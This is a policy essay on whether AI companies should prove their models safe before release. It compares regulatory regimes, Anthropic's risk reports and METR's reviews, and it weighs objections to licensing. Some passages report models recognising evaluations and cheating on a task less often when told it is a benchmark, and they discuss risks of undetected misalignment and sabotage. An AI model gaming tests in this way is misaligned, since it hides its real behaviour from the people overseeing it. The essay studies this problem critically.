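The external auditors will be second-party auditors, like HireVue's. They may be rigorous, but the announced deadlines don't specify what they must look for, whether they must publish their findings, or what happens if they find a model unsafe. The companies can therefore largely set the terms of review under the accord.

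When the federal government compels AI companies to act, it mostly does so after release. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had sent Anthropic and OpenAI subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over information. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency was investigating possible violations of consumer protection law and sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

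The commission enforces the law after the fact, so it has to show that a company acted unfairly or deceptively, and the products stay on sale while it investigates. Even so, Anthropic has said that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models. Disclosure laws can make such cases easier, because investigators can compare a company's conduct with the safety commitments it has published.

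Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported that the commission's chairman would co-lead the task force with the director of national intelligence. The chairman therefore helps run a voluntary scheme with two companies that the commission is investigating.

Congress could still change who has the power to stop a release. Mowshowitz describes a leaked Anthropic draft of a federal bill that would override significant parts of state law and appears to make it very hard for the executive branch to block a model. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the draft better.

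| Regime | Who judges the evidence | Standard | Who can stop a release | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk applications (from December 2027) | Usually the maker; sometimes a notified body | The Act's requirements, with "acceptable" remaining risk | A notified body in some cases; otherwise authorities, afterwards | Mostly self-assessment, with permission for some products |
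| EU, models with systemic risk | The developer, then the AI Office if it chooses | Broad duties to assess and reduce risk | The Commission, usually afterwards | Filing, with possible review |
| California, SB 53 | The developer | Its own published framework | Nobody under this law | Disclosure |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The developer, with a state office overseeing it | Its own published framework | Nobody under this law | Disclosure |
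| White House Accord | An auditor the company hires | Minimum internal standards, due January 2027 | Nobody but the company | Voluntary review |

### Anthropic's case for its own models

Anthropic's risk reports are examples of the evidence a developer can provide in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in particular circumstances. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a trial run in October, assessed the risk from misaligned models, which act on aims their developers did not intend. It rated the risk that such models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, judged the risk from the company's models to be low as of July.

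In its August argument, Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can hide, that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm, and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

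Anthropic bases its claim about unnoticed misalignment on four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, an examination of how it trained the current models, and tests of those models. It considers two of these enough to show only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely", so its conclusion of "very unlikely" depends on combining the evidence. Combining it is reasonable if the four kinds could not all be wrong for the same reason. A model that recognises tests and behaves well in them could undermine more than one kind, and Anthropic lists as a limitation of the report that this may be more common than it believes.

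In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree with Anthropic that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

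The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited gets weaker as models become more capable, and capability is hard to measure. In June, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to test Claude Mythos 5 before release and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR based this judgment partly on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

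Review has improved Anthropic's evidence at least once. In May, METR (2026) found that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. But by then Anthropic had been selling Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model the report covered, since February.

Anthropic also had considerable control over what METR could publish. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. In November METR published a more thorough study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, for which it saw extensive private data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of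 the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions, but readers could not check much of the reasoning. A regulator with a legal right to see the evidence and a duty to keep trade secrets would avoid part of this problem, though the public would still have to trust its judgement.

In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold is part of Anthropic's own safety policy, so no public body had to settle the disagreement.

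A regulator with the power to refuse release would have had to decide whether to approve it despite METR's mixed verdict on misalignment. METR's best guess would support approval if Anthropic had to show only that the risk was probably low, but the same review would support refusal if the company had to rule out dangerous misalignment with confidence. Anthropic's current policy does not impose the stricter test either. According to Calvin's criticism, as Mowshowitz reports it, the latest version dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks.

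## What are the strongest objections, and how are they answered?

### Can anyone prove that a system is safe?

A developer told by a regulator to rule out dangerous misalignment with confidence could fairly reply that no amount of testing would do it. Lyons (2026) makes the general form of this argument in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Like Carpenter and Ezell, Lyons thinks that AI, unlike a drug, can fail in ways nobody has imagined, so nobody can estimate how likely those failures are. Lyons accepts that government certification could reduce some risks, but thinks it would give at most a false sense of security.

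Even a failure that testers can describe is hard to rule out if it is rare. Suppose a system fails once in every 10,000 uses. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is 0.9999ⁿ, which drops to 5% when n is about 30,000. A company therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000. If one trial fails, it needs about 47,000 in total. A system that passes could still fail up to 100 times a day, on average, if people use it a million times a day. To show with the same confidence that a system used that often would fail less than once a year, the company would need more than a billion trials without a failure.

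The trials also have to resemble real use, which is doubtful if a model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic has found signs that this suspicion often affects what its models do. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Claude Mythos 5.2 model and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts. The figures for three other recent Claude models were 32% to 36%. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much.

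In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, the generally available version of the same model, a task with an obvious way to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. But if the result holds more widely, a regulator relying on tests that the model recognised would underestimate cheating almost fivefold, and running more of the same tests wouldn't correct the error. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates advanced models, expects the problem to become harder to detect, because more capable models should be better at concealing their awareness of being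 tested.

The usual reply is that drug regulators don't ask for certainty either. If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial has a particular side effect, the same arithmetic shows only that the effect is probably rarer than 1 in 1,000. The FDA can still approve the drug, because it weighs benefits against risks and keeps monitoring the drug after it goes on sale. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, described a stricter standard than the FDA's when he spoke in 2026 of releasing AI models only once they were "proven safe".

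This reply answers much of Lyons's argument. A burden of proof matters only when the evidence is inconclusive. Uncertainty is therefore a reason to choose the standard of proof carefully, but it does not show that the public should bear the risk. Lyons also wants to rely on companies' "superior knowledge of their own models", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that those companies cannot predict their models' failures.

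Adequate evidence is a realistic standard for the warehouse hiring tool. The reply is weaker for a frontier model, because a regulator cannot weigh benefits against a risk that nobody can estimate. Better tests might reduce this problem, as might relying less on a single decision. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) recommends staged release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. A company could start with a small group of customers and use evidence from their use of the model to justify each expansion. This would keep the burden of proof on the company, but it would not help if the model did irreversible damage in the first stage.

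### What does delay cost?

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson's essay for the Federalist Society, *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023), warns that formal approval would slow an industry that updates its products weekly or even daily, and that many assessments would be out of date before they were finished. A sequel, *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026), argues that the FDA's caution has killed people. The agency first approved propranolol, a heart drug, in 1968, three years after Europeans could get it, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978.

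The sequel cites expert estimates that delays to beta blockers caused thousands of deaths a year, and that FDA delays in general caused tens of thousands per decade. These figures are rough at best, since thousands of deaths a year from beta-blocker delays alone would add up to tens of thousands in a decade, leaving little room for deaths from delays to other drugs. The essay's point about incentives is stronger. The public blames officials who approve a harmful drug but rarely notices the people who die while a good drug waits for approval, so officials have a reason to be too cautious.

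The benefits of caution are also hard to see. The sulfanilamide deaths are easy to count because the product went on sale, but nobody can identify the American children who escaped harm because the FDA refused to approve thalidomide. A fair estimate would also include the dangerous drugs that companies never submitted because they expected a refusal. The historical cases show that both kinds of error can be deadly, but not which has killed more people.

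The sequel contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop and register a drug with the 10 to 15 months that an AI model often stays in commercial use. The comparison is misleading because most of those years are spent on research and trials, while the FDA's review typically takes 6 to 10 months. But even that review would take up at least 40% of a model's commercial life, and possibly all of it, so the objection is serious for any regulator that works at the FDA's pace.

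How much the public loses from a delay also depends on what people can use in the meantime. If an older model is already on sale, they lose only the new model's improvements, though these could be valuable if, for instance, the new model can spot a disease that the old one misses. A regulator could reduce the loss by giving some users early access. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos model from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, but gave access to a small group of companies, including Amazon and Google, so they could improve their defences. Lyons cites this as evidence that companies can police themselves. It also shows that a delay need not apply to everyone. But Anthropic made the decision alone, and a less careful competitor might have released the model.

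### Would rivals abroad gain?

Thierer and Chilson expected developers to move to other countries if approval became too bureaucratic, and Lyons blames European rules for delaying products and discouraging investment. In *Artificial Power*, a report from the AI Now Institute, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) reply that the idea of an AI arms race with China has become a way to promote the industry and avoid regulatory scrutiny. Companies may use the argument this way, but it could still be correct.

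A better reply is that an approval requirement covers everyone who wants to sell in a country. A Swiss drug maker needs FDA approval to sell in the United States, just as an American one does, and the AI Now Institute notes that the FDA can have suspect imports detained at the border. A developer that wanted American customers would gain little by moving abroad. Border controls would work less well against a model that anyone can download.

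The reply also does little to reassure countries that worry about military power or the pace of research, because neither depends on sales. A rule that required permission before training, as *Certified Safe* proposed, would slow American developers while leaving foreign ones free to continue. The objection is therefore stronger against controls on development than against controls on sale. This is a problem for people who fear that a model can do damage before its release, because controls on sale would not prevent that damage.

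### Who benefits from a licence?

Lyons writes that economists were less surprised than most people when Sam Altman asked the Senate in 2023 to license powerful AI. Lyons doesn't doubt that Altman was sincere, but points out that OpenAI can afford the cost of compliance far more easily than a new competitor can. Thierer and Chilson add that an agency devoted to one industry is especially prone to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. The agency and the established companies both dislike disruption, and companies that help write the first rules can shape them in their own favor.

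The AI Now Institute's study of the FDA supports much of this. It calls the FDA a clear example of how regulatory hurdles reduce competition, and warns that a similar regime for AI could produce "check-box certification". By one 2022 estimate, applicants' fees pay for 65% of the FDA's work. The FDA negotiates these fees with the industry every five years, reports to companies on how it spends them and whether it meets its deadlines, and meets the industry more often than it meets the public. Staff also move between the agency and the industry. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, joined the board of the drug company Pfizer within four months of announcing his resignation.

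An AI regulator would face another conflict of interest. It would probably need to rent large amounts of computing power to test models, and the main American suppliers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, sell AI products themselves.

The AI Now Institute's answer is to assume that the industry will try to influence the regulator, and to design the agency so that companies cannot set its agenda. This is sensible but difficult. Paying for the agency out of taxes would remove its dependence on fees but make it depend on politicians, and AI Now also says that fees give the FDA enough money for its reviews. *A Roadmap for Action*, the final chapter of AI Now's *Artificial Power*, reports that only two US enforcement agencies were known to have the skills to investigate AI in January 2025, and that both have since had their technical teams cut significantly.

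Lawmakers can protect small companies by exempting them, as California does for developers with revenue below $500 million, though this also exempts a small company with a dangerous model from the main duties. Thierer and Chilson would rather leave each use of AI to an agency that already knows the field, such as transport or medicine. This would reduce the risk of creating a single AI regulator that the industry captures, and it fits AI Now's finding that approval works best for applications. But it would leave general-purpose models without an obvious regulator.

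The objection that companies would capture the regulator largely holds. The best defence of requiring approval is that companies that choose their own auditors, as they can now, already have much of the influence that capture would give them.

### Is approval a form of censorship?

Courts in the United States presume that a prior restraint, an order that stops speech before it reaches the public, is unconstitutional. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that requiring approval for tools that generate speech looks very much like a prior restraint. On this view, a chatbot company shouldn't need a government licence, just as a newspaper doesn't need one to publish.

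*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a study of the lawsuits that licensing might provoke, concludes that the First Amendment's protection of free speech probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights, the numbers it learns in training. If courts agree, the government would have a stronger legal case for restricting the release of a trained model than for restricting publication of the methods behind it. The study argues that approval systems for aircraft, drugs and nuclear power could still serve as templates for AI licensing, provided that regulators respect the constitutional limits.

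The content of the test probably matters too. Testing whether a model can break into a power company's network measures its ability to do damage, but testing whether its answers about immigration are accurate would require officials to judge political speech. The AI Now Institute expects regulators to have the same trouble defining "safe" or "accurate" content for AI as they have had with social media. It also suggests that a rule triggered by the sale of a product may be safer than one triggered by marketing, like the FDA's.

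Even a law that only required disclosure could be challenged in court. Technology companies have argued that a Texas law requiring social media platforms to explain how they moderate content violates the First Amendment. In 2024 the Supreme Court sent that case back to the lower courts. Supporters of disclosure rely on an older decision that gives the government more freedom to require factual, uncontroversial information. The Court also ruled in 2024 that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so Congress would have to give an AI regulator its powers explicitly.

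The free speech objection therefore limits what an American regulator could test, but it doesn't rule out requiring approval. It is weakest against narrow tests of dangerous abilities and against applications such as the hiring tool, which an employer uses to make decisions about people.

### Would lawsuits work better?

Lyons prefers to let people sue when AI harms them. Each case would show which abilities and design choices cause real injuries, and the industry could develop standards from those cases. Lyons admits this would be slower and messier than licensing, but thinks it would adapt better and do less to protect large companies. Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, makes a related case for product liability, the law on defective products. According to The Regulatory Review's *Bridging the AI Regulatory Gap Through Product Liability*, Sharkey argues that the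 threat of lawsuits deters carelessness and forces companies to reveal risks that regulators could not have predicted.

Lawsuits are difficult because someone has to prove what caused the harm. A rejected applicant for the warehouse job would first have to discover that the employer had used an AI tool, then get the evidence, and then perhaps show that a fair tool would have led to a job offer. The victim of a fraudulent email may never find out which model wrote it. The AI Now Institute calls liability and causation "significant barriers" in cases about AI. Ordinary lawsuits also leave the burden of proof with the injured person, which AI Now set out to change.

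Lawmakers could shift some of the burden of proof to the company during a lawsuit, as US employment law already does for hiring tests. That would help when the harm is limited and someone can trace it to an AI system. It would help much less with a catastrophe, because a company cannot pay more than it owns and money cannot undo a permanent loss.

Approval and liability can also conflict. In *Riegel v. Medtronic*, the US Supreme Court decided that full premarket approval of a medical device blocks most product liability claims under state law. If an AI law worked this way, a company that won approval on weak evidence would also be protected from most lawsuits by people its system harmed. Sharkey proposes allowing lawsuits that reveal a risk the FDA did not consider when it approved the product. Under such a rule, liability would be a useful addition to approval, but it is best suited to replacing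 approval for harms that are small enough to compensate and easy enough to trace.

### Does product approval miss the real problem?

The most awkward objection comes from AI Now's own work. In *Artificial Power*, Brennan and colleagues criticise "blinkered questions of whether one AI system or application is good or bad", but a regulator that approves products has to ask whether each system is good enough to release. They think the public should worry less about whether ChatGPT is useful than about whether OpenAI's power, and its ties to Microsoft, are good for society. That concern would remain even if the technology worked well.

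The AI Now Institute still puts the burden of proof on companies. *A Roadmap for Action* repeats the Zero Trust framework's rule that companies must prove their case at each phase, and applies it to businesses that use AI as well as those that build it. The chapter calls for testing applications for safety and efficacy before release. It would bar general-purpose models from settings such as nuclear facilities, the military and the electricity grid until they had passed traditional safety engineering tests. Independent third parties would provide oversight, and councils of affected people would have a say in whether an organisation uses a system at all.

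AI Now also makes demands that target power directly. It wants to ban the use of surveillance data to set prices or wages, and the use of AI to deny health insurance claims. It would make companies delete models trained on illegally obtained data. It also suggests banning the largest cloud computing companies from investing in or partnering with competing AI companies.

AI Now's 2023 proposal is consistent as a package, because its product tests deal with faulty systems and its other measures deal with powerful companies. But a legislature could adopt the tests without the other measures. A dominant company whose model passed every test would then keep its control over data and computing power and gain an official endorsement that smaller rivals might struggle to afford, so approval alone could make the concentration of power worse. The part of the proposal that best avoids this problem is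 the demand that dominant platforms prove their acquisitions would not harm competition, which is also the part least like drug regulation.
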